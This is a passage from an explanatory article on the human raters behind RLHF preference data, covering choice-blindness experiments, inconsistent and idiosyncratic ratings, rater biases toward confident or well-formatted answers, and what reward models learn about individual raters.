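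These penalties are again averages, but individuals seem to differ. When a separate group of 30 people did the same task and then explained their ratings, nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, though people's accounts of their own reasons are not always reliable. Witchel and colleagues also describe earlier research in which professional recruiters who were weak spellers penalised misspelt applications less than other recruiters did. What one reader marks as an error may also be correct in another's dialect, and the same problem arises with reward models.

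### Bad facts against bad grammar

None of these experiments used answers from a language model or asked readers to choose between two texts. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, did both, in the early months of GPT-4. They took 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each, which they then checked and edited. Six kinds were about 100 words long:

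- a correct answer;
- answers with one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones;
- an answer with the spelling errors of an advanced learner of English;
- an answer with the grammatical errors of an intermediate learner.

The other six were of the same types but about 50 words long. The errors were obvious. One answer with major factual errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, and its ungrammatical counterpart had grammatical errors in almost every clause.

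The study paired each kind of answer with every other kind on each question, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. On Mechanical Turk, 377 raters in the United States judged about 14 comparisons each. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. GPT-4 also served as a judge.

Wu and Aji summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each kind of answer starts with 1,000 points, gains points when it wins and loses points when it loses, and an unexpected result moves the ratings further. If answers A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

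$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, with 174 Elo points to one point of reward. For the longer answers, the ratings and the expected scores they imply were:

| Judges | Major factual errors | Grammatical errors | Expected score of the factually wrong answer against the ungrammatical one |
|---|---|---|---|
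| Crowd | 1025 | 1015 | 51% |
| Experts | 892 | 1108 | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 861 | 771 | 63% |

Wu and Aji concluded that judges favour answers with factual errors over answers that are short or ungrammatical. On grammar, this conclusion fits GPT-4 well but not the human judges. The experts preferred ungrammatical answers to those with factual errors by a wide margin, though each kind of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. The crowd rated answers with factual errors ten points above ungrammatical ones, a lead small enough to be chance even with 880 comparisons for each kind of answer. That lead corresponds to a reward gap of 0.06, less than the 0.08 that two people in a pool of 40 produced in the earlier example.

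The crowd penalised both kinds of error, rating the correct answer at 1091, about 70 points above either flawed version. But length mattered more. The crowd rated a correct 50-word answer at 970, well below the long answer with major factual errors.

These findings describe tendencies shared across raters. Each person made about 14 judgements, spread over many kinds of answer, so the near-tie in the group's results could include some raters who mainly objected to bad grammar and others who mainly objected to factual errors.

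Wu and Aji then asked the judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This improved GPT-4's judgements, which now penalised major factual errors more than bad grammar on accuracy, with ratings of 794 for answers with major factual errors and 1018 for ungrammatical answers. The crowd's judgements hardly changed. On accuracy, the crowd rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major factual errors at 955. Even on language, it rated the correct answer only 45 points above the ungrammatical one, which implies an expected score of 56%. The gap was 117 points for the experts and 855 for GPT-4. Separate ratings help when a judge has detected an error but given it the wrong weight, and they don't help raters who never detected the error.

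### Confident and complex wording

Wording can also affect whether raters detect a factual error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

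More assertive and more complex answers received slightly higher quality scores, and cautious answers received the lowest. Across all the answers, quality scores correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Causation could partly run the other way, since an answer's quality may make it sound more assertive.

Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. A rater with no preference for confident prose could therefore still reward it because they believe what it says. Complex wording had no comparable effect on how often crowdworkers reported factual errors.

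In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these irrelevant answers as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge truth independently of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgments of it. If so, a word that irritates a rater could lower their view of an answer's accuracy as well as its style, much as misspellings lowered trust in the paragraphs about multiple sclerosis.

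Hosking and colleagues combined several people's judgements of each answer, so their results concern a bias that raters share. The results also hint at how this bias affects trained models. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of perceived quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in other ways.

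### What still divides readers of fluent text

In Hosking and colleagues' data, fewer than 1% of answers contained spelling or grammar errors, already too few to affect the quality scores. Raters who compare answers from current models seldom see sentences like those Wu and Aji tested. They usually choose between two correctly written texts, and recent studies give some idea of what influences their choice.

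In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people compared alternative corrections of faulty sentences. When they reached a consensus and only one of the two corrections was a rewrite, they preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time, while language models acting as judges preferred it 66.7% of the time. These percentages appear to rest on only a dozen pairs, but they suggest that people don't always want the smallest change that makes a sentence correct.

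In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) studied polish more directly. They asked 20 language technology researchers to compare passages from scientific papers with versions that GPT-3.5, an old model, had tried to improve. The originals were already competent prose, so the choice depended largely on style. On average, the researchers found the new versions clearer (by 0.38 standard deviations) and more exciting (by 0.26).

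The average effects on authenticity and trustworthiness were only about 0.1, but these averages hide disagreement between raters. Some clearly favoured the human originals on these two qualities, while others strongly preferred the rewrites. This evidence is limited because each person judged only 20 pairs and each pair had only two raters, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in the passages each person received.

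Raters can disagree substantially about copy-editing, which includes points of usage such as the choice between "less" and "fewer". In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), three people judged which of two texts was closer to a reference text. Their agreement score was 0.779 for content, 0.641 for style and 0.400 for copy-editing. They often answered "both", so many of the differences may have been too small to notice. They were also judging similarity rather than preference.

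Professional training may narrow the differences. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), five professional copy-editors marked passages that showed signs of "slop", a popular term for poor AI-generated text. They disagreed mostly about how to label a fault, and less often about which words were at fault. Neither study changed a single point of usage while keeping the rest of the text the same, so neither shows how many raters would object to "less loads".

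*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines votes on Compar:IA, a French site where users compare two anonymous answers. Of the formatting, length and language features it analyzes, bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable association with winning. These are shared tendencies, and the association does not prove that bold text caused the votes.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates both the average of such tastes and how much they vary between users. With the judged accuracy of the answers held fixed, users differed most over links, emoji and tables, and then over hedging, length and bold text. For each of these features except length, the spread between users was larger than the average taste. The average user was close to indifferent to hedging, but the spread was three to eight times as large as the average, depending on the kind of hedging.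 A pool of raters with a modest average preference for confident answers can therefore include many people who prefer hedged ones.

Style also mattered about as much as substance. An average user chose an answer with a perfect accuracy score over an otherwise similar one with a score of 7 only 57% of the time, and chose an answer one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. These estimates come from answers that differed in many ways at once, rather than from pairs that differed in a single feature, so the estimated effect of a feature such as a table may partly reflect other features that tend to accompany it.

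Few of these tastes are peculiar to individual users. An estimated 46% of users dislike emoji, nearly enough to cancel out the preferences of the rest in a reward model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. Only 9% prefer shorter answers, so the other users' preferences would outweigh theirs.

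## Experiments on whether raters can explain their own choices

Psychologists have had reason since the 1970s to distrust people's explanations of their own choices. This casts doubt on the simplest way to find out what swayed a rater, which is to ask. If raters' answers were reliable, developers could use them to discount a choice based on the word "fewer" and keep one based on accuracy.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. The researchers discovered the position effect by accident, after failing to influence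 choices through the smell of the garments.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to study the same problem in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People objected on the spot to only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). A generous count that included later reports raised this to no more than 26%. When people missed a swap, they explained the choice they had not made with as much confidence and detail as their real choices. Some praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others described the face they had picked, and one mentioned a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

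The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found that people noticed no more than a third of swaps between jams they had tasted or teas they had smelled. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half of the swaps.

A rater who gives a false reason for a choice may still have a stable preference. For example, a rater may pick "fewer" nine times out of ten but always say the chosen answer is "clearer". Another rater may give the same reason but choose on a whim. The second rater's choices are label noise, unless something in the task, such as the position of the answers, pushes them in one direction.

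The stocking experiment shows only that people can fail to name a cause of their choice. Each person chose once, between identical goods, so it cannot show whether anyone had a stable taste, and the preference for the right-hand side was a bias the participants shared. Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in general. Their own predictions were no better, since most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect. Developers who guess what influences their raters may do equally badly.

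*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, objects that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused a decision, which is different from being aware of making it. This limits what the experiment implies about introspection. But preference data depend on what causes raters' choices, so the objection doesn't make their explanations any more useful.

A replication by Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, provides better evidence for stable but poorly explained tastes. Its 32 participants in Singapore objected to 17% of swapped faces at the time. They then rated every face separately, and 25 of them did so again about two weeks later. On the first day, the swap had weakened their preference. They rated the face they had originally chosen 0.38 standard deviations above its rival,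 compared with 0.68 for pairs where they had only made a choice. Two weeks later the gap was about 0.55 in both cases, so the original preference had outlasted the swap's effect. Some faces appeal to nearly everyone, so most participants probably shared part of that preference, and the result is only weak evidence about idiosyncratic preferences.

### Swapping the answers that raters chose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the card trick to raters' work. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer, labelled as the participant's choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. On four of each person's ten pages, 200 in all, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

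Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by this measure. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. Wu then used language models to classify which answer each justification described, checked the models' classifications by hand, and had additional models review some of them.

| What the justification described | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 69 | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
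| The swapped answer | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither answer in particular (generic) | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |
| The swap itself | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |

One participant explained their choice by praising the "clear list of steps", but they had rejected the answer with a list and chosen the one without. A developer who trusted that explanation would record the choice as evidence that the participant likes lists.

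In Wu's main example, the question is why Lucifer is called the "morning star". One participant chose an answer explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky, that people associated it with the Devil, and that the association may have passed to Lucifer. The next page showed the rejected answer instead. It described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun, but did not explain the name. The participant called this "specific and accurate information" and cited the comparison with the moon and the sun.

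That comparison appears only in the rejected answer, so it can't have been the reason for the choice. The real reason could have been that the chosen answer tried to explain the name, that it was longer, or that it opened with "That's a great question". Nothing in the justification helps to decide between these.

The headline figure is easy to misread. In ordinary data collection, nobody swaps the answers, and the software records the choice before the rater explains it. The experiment therefore doesn't imply that 91% of preference labels are wrong. It casts doubt on the explanations, and mainly on the 42 that described the wrong answer. The 69 that described the original answer suggest that those participants still remembered something of what they had liked, even though they raised no objection. (Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, an experiment that belongs with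 the training studies below.)

The sample was small, and each participant contributed four of the 200 trials, so the published range of 86% to 94% for undetected swaps is probably too narrow. The page also showed only the swapped answer, so participants had to compare it with their memory of two unfamiliar texts. Many professional tools keep both answers on the screen, and raters using them would probably catch more swaps.

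Participants may have forgotten some choices because their preferences were weak. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not far above chance. They may have had little preference on many pairs, paid little attention, or had firm tastes that differed from those of the original raters. Each participant judged each pair only once, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. It supports the view that people give unreliable accounts of their choices, but it doesn't show whether those choices reflected stable tastes.

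Participants may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Nine of the 39 who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu recruited only people with approval rates of at least 95% on Prolific, and workers who depend on their approval rates may prefer not to dispute what the software shows them.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this possibility by measuring pupils, which widen with surprise. Across two experiments, 64 people chose between photographs or faces and sometimes saw the rejected picture presented as the one they had chosen. Their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap, and in both experiments people had noticed swaps they did not report at the time. The researchers conclude that people mostly hesitate to speak up and are much less blind to their choices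 than earlier studies suggested.

Their evidence is strong enough to treat the 91% figure as an upper limit on real blindness in Wu's experiment, but it doesn't show how much lower the true figure is. Only 11 people in the first experiment provided pupil data for trials they never reported, and a pupil may react to something odd before the person can say what has changed. The pictures were also easier to take in at a glance than two paragraphs of text.

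Participants who notice a swap but don't report it are nearly as much of a problem for a developer as those who miss it, because anyone who knowingly defends the wrong answer has still written a false explanation. All these experiments report how often people in general missed or ignored a swap, and none examines whether a particular rater could describe an idiosyncratic preference. Some preference datasets allow a more direct check, comparing raters' written explanations with the features that predict their choices.

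### Whether there is a stable preference to explain

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether raters have preferences at all. They place responses on a spectrum by how much each reveals about the rater's values. Non-attitudes, at one end, come from people who have no opinion but answer because someone asked. The idea comes from survey research in the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, months apart, were often barely related. Next are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. Genuine preferences, at the other end, stay much the same over time and under different wordings. A separate category, measurement artefacts, covers responses from people who misread the answer or misunderstood the task.

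They looked for signs of each in two datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries score chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers found pairs of similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

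Both figures include differences that even a consistent rater could have good reason for. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved practically identical answers. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar prompts. In four of these pairs, the researchers themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other.

The remaining three pairs in PluriHarms each made the same request in different words, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the first wording also received a higher average rating, 80 against 65, so some of one person's apparent inconsistency is a reaction to alarming words that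 other raters share.

The clearest evidence of unstable judgement comes from 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave different scores to identical answers from the same model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

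Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions depend heavily on judgement, because the researchers decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. That test almost guaranteed that greetings would count as non-attitudes. They also examined only scores that had changed, so the 25 cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

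Their most striking result concerns which raters to keep. For each rater $a$ and harm theme $t$, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated an inconsistency ratio:

$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a}^{\text{rand}}(t)\big]}$$

The ratio divides the variance of the rater's scores on prompts within the theme by the average variance of equally large random samples from all of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across randomly chosen prompts, while a low ratio means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the theme.

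The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, which labelled a prompt harmful if most members scored it above 50. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. In a more detailed account, the label changed on 17 prompts for panels drawn from the consistent half and on 11 for panels drawn from the inconsistent half, each compared with panels drawn from all raters.

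This result shows that harm labels can depend heavily on who remains in the pool. It doesn't show that the excluded raters lacked stable opinions, because the ratio compares scores for different prompts. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt that mentions self-harm, while another gives 20 to questions about avoiding the risks and 90 to requests for methods. The second rater has a much higher variance within the theme, even if both would repeat their own scores exactly a month later. Filtering on this ratio could remove people who draw careful distinctions, along with a minority view they hold consistently.

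Little of the inconsistency came from differences between individual raters. In the researchers' statistical model, the harm theme accounted for about half of the unexplained variation in the ratio, and the individual rater for about a ninth. Demographic and psychological measures predicted almost none of the inconsistency. The finding is therefore mainly about how raters in general treat different topics. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. The PluriHarms ratings are also scores for prompts, not choices between two answers.

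### What repeated labels would show

Repeated choices distinguish raters with a preference from indifferent ones, as described earlier, even when a rater cannot put the preference into words. If someone who has forgotten the first choice sees the same pair again, and picks one particular answer with probability $p$ each time, the two choices agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The rater who picks "fewer" 90% of the time would repeat their earlier choice on 82% of pairs that differ only in that word, while an indifferent rater would do so on 50%. Many cases will lie in between. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses an answer 75% of the time has a weak preference that may be worth learning. That person would repeat their earlier choice about 63% of the time.

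They recommend that repeats make up 5–8% of each rater's work, with 15–20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between a pair and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. This many repeats is enough to expose someone who answers at random, but it would rarely reveal a taste for "fewer", because few of the repeated pairs would differ in that word. A test for a specific taste needs counterfactual pairs, with a new topic each time so that raters can't rely on memory of an earlier choice.

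The two answers also need to swap sides on the second showing. Otherwise, a rater who always picked the right-hand answer, like many of the people who judged the stockings, would look perfectly consistent. With the sides swapped, that rater would choose a different answer the second time.

Also asking raters for their reasons would separate the remaining cases. A rater who keeps choosing "fewer" but only mentions clarity has a stable taste and can't, or doesn't, state it. A rater who claims to care about grammar but splits evenly on such pairs believes they have a taste that their choices don't show. None of the experiments described here combined these steps with answers from a language model, and Wu lists repeated testing as future work.

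The timing of repeats also matters, because a rater's taste might change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under prolonged strain will favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, offer unconditional validation and delay practical advice. The strain could come from disturbing prompts in the preference task or carry over from other work, such as labelling violent material.

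They have no data showing that this happens, and their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. Their most direct prediction is that raters like validation more as their total exposure to distressing content grows, but testing this requires records that only the companies and their vendors have. Their proposed pilot study would measure the style of model answers and could not show that raters' stress had caused it.

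Researchers could test for such a shared bias by having raters label the same pairs before and after a period of distressing work, while a comparison group labels them before and after neutral work. Raters without stable tastes would change their choices in both directions, whereas the predicted effect would shift the exposed group towards the more validating answers.

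## What preference datasets reveal about individual raters

The experiments described so far gave people tasks designed to expose a taste or a false explanation. Preference datasets contain far more choices, made by raters during ordinary work, and a few record who made each choice. Researchers have used these datasets to study how often raters agree, what they disagree about, and whether a model learns particular raters' habits.

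### How often raters agree, and how few of them do most of the work

Ouyang and colleagues reported that pairs of raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data chose the same answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. A second group, whom OpenAI hired to test the finished model, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, although they hadn't taken the screening test.

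An agreement rate doesn't show whether raters have different tastes, because label noise alone can produce the same rate. If one answer in every pair is better and each rater picks it 84% of the time and slips on the rest, two raters agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). The rate is the same if nobody slips but, on every pair, 84% of raters firmly prefer one answer and 16% firmly prefer the other, so that all the disagreement comes from taste.

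Agreement was lower in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared their judgements with the raters' on about 320 pairs and agreed with them about 63% of the time. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. The model was trained on many raters' choices, and averaging over them apparently cancelled out some of the noise or personal taste that separated each rater from the researchers.

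Raters' individual preferences cancel out less when a few people supply most of the data. When Bai and colleagues looked for their most prolific raters, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. One such rater carries almost as much weight as all the raters who cared about "fewer" in the earlier example. The pool of raters changed as the project went on, so the shares in the finished dataset may differ.

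Anthropic mostly let these raters decide for themselves what counted as helpful. It kept those who wrote well and had interesting conversations, on the theory that they would also judge answers better. That may have favoured people with strong views about prose, though nobody tested this. However, the dataset excludes comparisons where the rater marked the weakest preference on the scale, which should remove many near-ties that a slight personal preference would have decided.

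The usual checks on a reward model wouldn't reveal a prolific rater's habits. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model to evaluate a policy trained against the other. They warned that both models might fail in the same way. A rater who had labelled thousands of comparisons would presumably have brought the same tastes to both halves.

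### What raters disagree about

Most preference datasets give only one label per pair of answers or publish only the majority's choice. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in score.

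Raters disputed 39% of answer pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, where a disputed pair is one in which raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

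| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, for example in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One style of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
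| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Length ranks first in both columns, even though raters as a group tend to favour longer answers. Raters can therefore share a bias and still disagree a good deal about the same feature. Zhang and colleagues attribute a modest share of disagreements to errors and conclude that most come from individual preferences.

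However, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs themselves, and when three of them classified the same examples independently, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.58 to 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also analysed the data pair by pair, so the table shows that raters often split over length, but not whether the same person wanted the shorter answer every time.

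Reward models mostly failed to reflect disagreements between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points when raters agreed and was nearly as large, at 1.34, when they had strong and opposite preferences. It fell to 0.86 when most raters had called the pair a tie.

### Whether a model learns its raters

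Disagreement among raters has a lasting effect on a reward model only if they disagree in consistent ways. Researchers can test for this consistency by giving a model the rater's identity, or by evaluating it on raters missing from its training data. The InstructGPT reward models lost only 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on unseen raters, but other kinds of data have produced much larger losses.

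Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of reasoning questions written by online workers. The work was very unevenly distributed. In CommonsenseQA, five of the 132 workers wrote about 70% of the examples. Including the writer's identity in the model's input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on the much larger MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be due to chance.

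The model could also recognise the busiest CommonsenseQA workers from the text alone, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 (1 is perfect). The researchers then held out all the examples by five less active OpenBookQA workers, repeating this with five different groups. Accuracy fell every time, by 12 to 23 points compared with a random split of the same size. The results for the other two datasets were mixed.

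Some workers may write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out the examples of one prolific worker at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed in MNLI. In the first two datasets, then, much of the difficulty came from the lack of training examples by that worker.

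The workers Geva and colleagues studied wrote the text themselves, whereas a rater usually chooses between answers that a model wrote. Raters for HH-RLHF did write their own prompts, though. Geva and colleagues didn't test preference pairs, but their results make it more plausible that a reward model could recognise someone who rated many examples from the prompt and score answers according to that person's preferences.

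In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied people who only judged text, which is closer to the rater's situation. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 raters had scored tweets, comments, emails and conversations for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They then trained Llama 3 8B, fitted with the same kind of scoring layer as a reward model, to predict each person's rating.

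Giving the model an arbitrary ID number for each rater substantially improved its predictions on new text when the rater was in the training data, but made no difference for new raters. Age, gender, race and education helped a little with raters in the training data, mainly those whose combination of attributes was unique in the data and so worked as an ID. The raters evidently had consistent habits that their demographic group did little to predict, and an average of 56 labels per person was enough for the model to learn some of these habits.

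Some differences between raters don't affect which answers they choose. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) used the PRISM ratings of chatbot answers, which run from 0 to 100. A pooled reward model correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 people who were not in its training data. Raj then fitted a line for each rater to convert the model's score into that person's rating, and moved each line part of the way towards the average to avoid overfitting. This reduced the typical error on new ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3.

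Most of that gain came from some people giving higher marks to everything, which, as in the email experiment, doesn't affect a comparison between two answers. Of six demographic attributes, only gender was reliably associated with generosity, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Part of the large remaining error probably comes from inconsistency, since Ghafouri and colleagues found people in the same dataset scoring similar answers at least 15 points apart.

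A small group of busy raters also limits how well any reward model can represent the wider population. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* derives a bound on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss over everyone. With $m$ raters who each supply $n$ labels, and leaving out a smaller term, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)}$$

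with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $W$ is the average variance of the loss within one person's choices, and $B$ is the variance between people in their average loss. More labels per person reduce the contribution of $W$ but not that of $B$, which only more people can reduce. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is smallest when every label comes from a different person. That would be the worst arrangement for finding out what any one person likes.

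### Extracting preferences from the choices

Researchers who count emoji or bullet points can find only the preferences they thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, devised a method that finds the features first and then tests which ones predict raters' choices:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its content. The researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's, which leaves a description of how the two differ.
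2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. This restriction encourages each feature to represent one recognisable difference, and its sign shows which answer has more of it.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in plain words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate reliably with its numerical values.
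4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature is related to raters' choices, with the difference in length held fixed.

For feature $j$, the regression is

$$P(\text{rater chooses A}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the amount by which answer A has more of the feature than answer B, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ is the effect of interest. Without the length term, a feature that tends to accompany long answers could appear to be a preference in its own right.

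Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. This analysis pools all the raters in each dataset, so it measures shared biases. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 48 percentage points. In votes from Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19 points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31.

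Some of these biases reversed between datasets. Reddit and Arena users liked informality and jokes, while raters for HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. A bias that nearly all raters in one dataset share may therefore reflect the setting in which they rated, and a developer who mixes datasets may be combining opposite preferences.

The features captured 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. They probably miss some differences in correctness, which embeddings represent poorly. They would almost certainly also miss a choice between "fewer" and "less", because 32 features have to cover all the main differences between answers. When the researchers allowed 128 features, they found a larger number of distinct ones but predicted raters' choices no better.

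Raters in Community Alignment sometimes explained why they chose an answer. The method had not used these explanations, so they could serve as a check on its features. When a language model compared 5,000 of them with the features, 60.4% matched at least one of the four most active features for that pair of answers, while 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features.

This is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice, but weaker evidence that the raters' explanations are true. An active feature is one on which the two answers differ, so a rater who mentions a visible difference will often produce a match, whether or not that difference decided the choice. The participants who defended swapped answers in Wu's experiment also mentioned real features of the text in front of them.

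### How much preferences vary between raters

Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, and many of its raters made hundreds. This allowed Movva and colleagues to fit a random-slopes model, in which each rater $a$ has a separate effect for each feature:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

The average effect across raters is $\beta_j$, and $\tau_j$ is the standard deviation of individual effects around it. The researchers estimated each rater's effect separately, then combined the estimates in a way that accounts for the random error in each.

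Raters differed most over paragraphs and lists. The standard deviation of this preference across raters (τ) was 0.42, and the next largest τ was 0.22. On average, raters disliked answers written in paragraphs, with an effect of −0.37 on the log-odds for each standard deviation of the feature. A rater one τ above that average would be close to indifferent (+0.05), and a rater one τ below it would dislike paragraphs about twice as much as average (−0.79). Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

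The table lists the five features on which raters differed most. The last column is calculated from the rounded averages and spreads, using the model's assumption that individual effects are normally distributed.

| Feature | Average effect | Spread between raters (τ) | Implied share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts in plain prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
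| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or philosophical reframing | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflection instead of practical detail | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

Features such as talk of food or outdoor activities were at the other end of the ranking. Their average effects were near zero and their spreads were about 0.07, so nearly everyone was close to indifferent to them.

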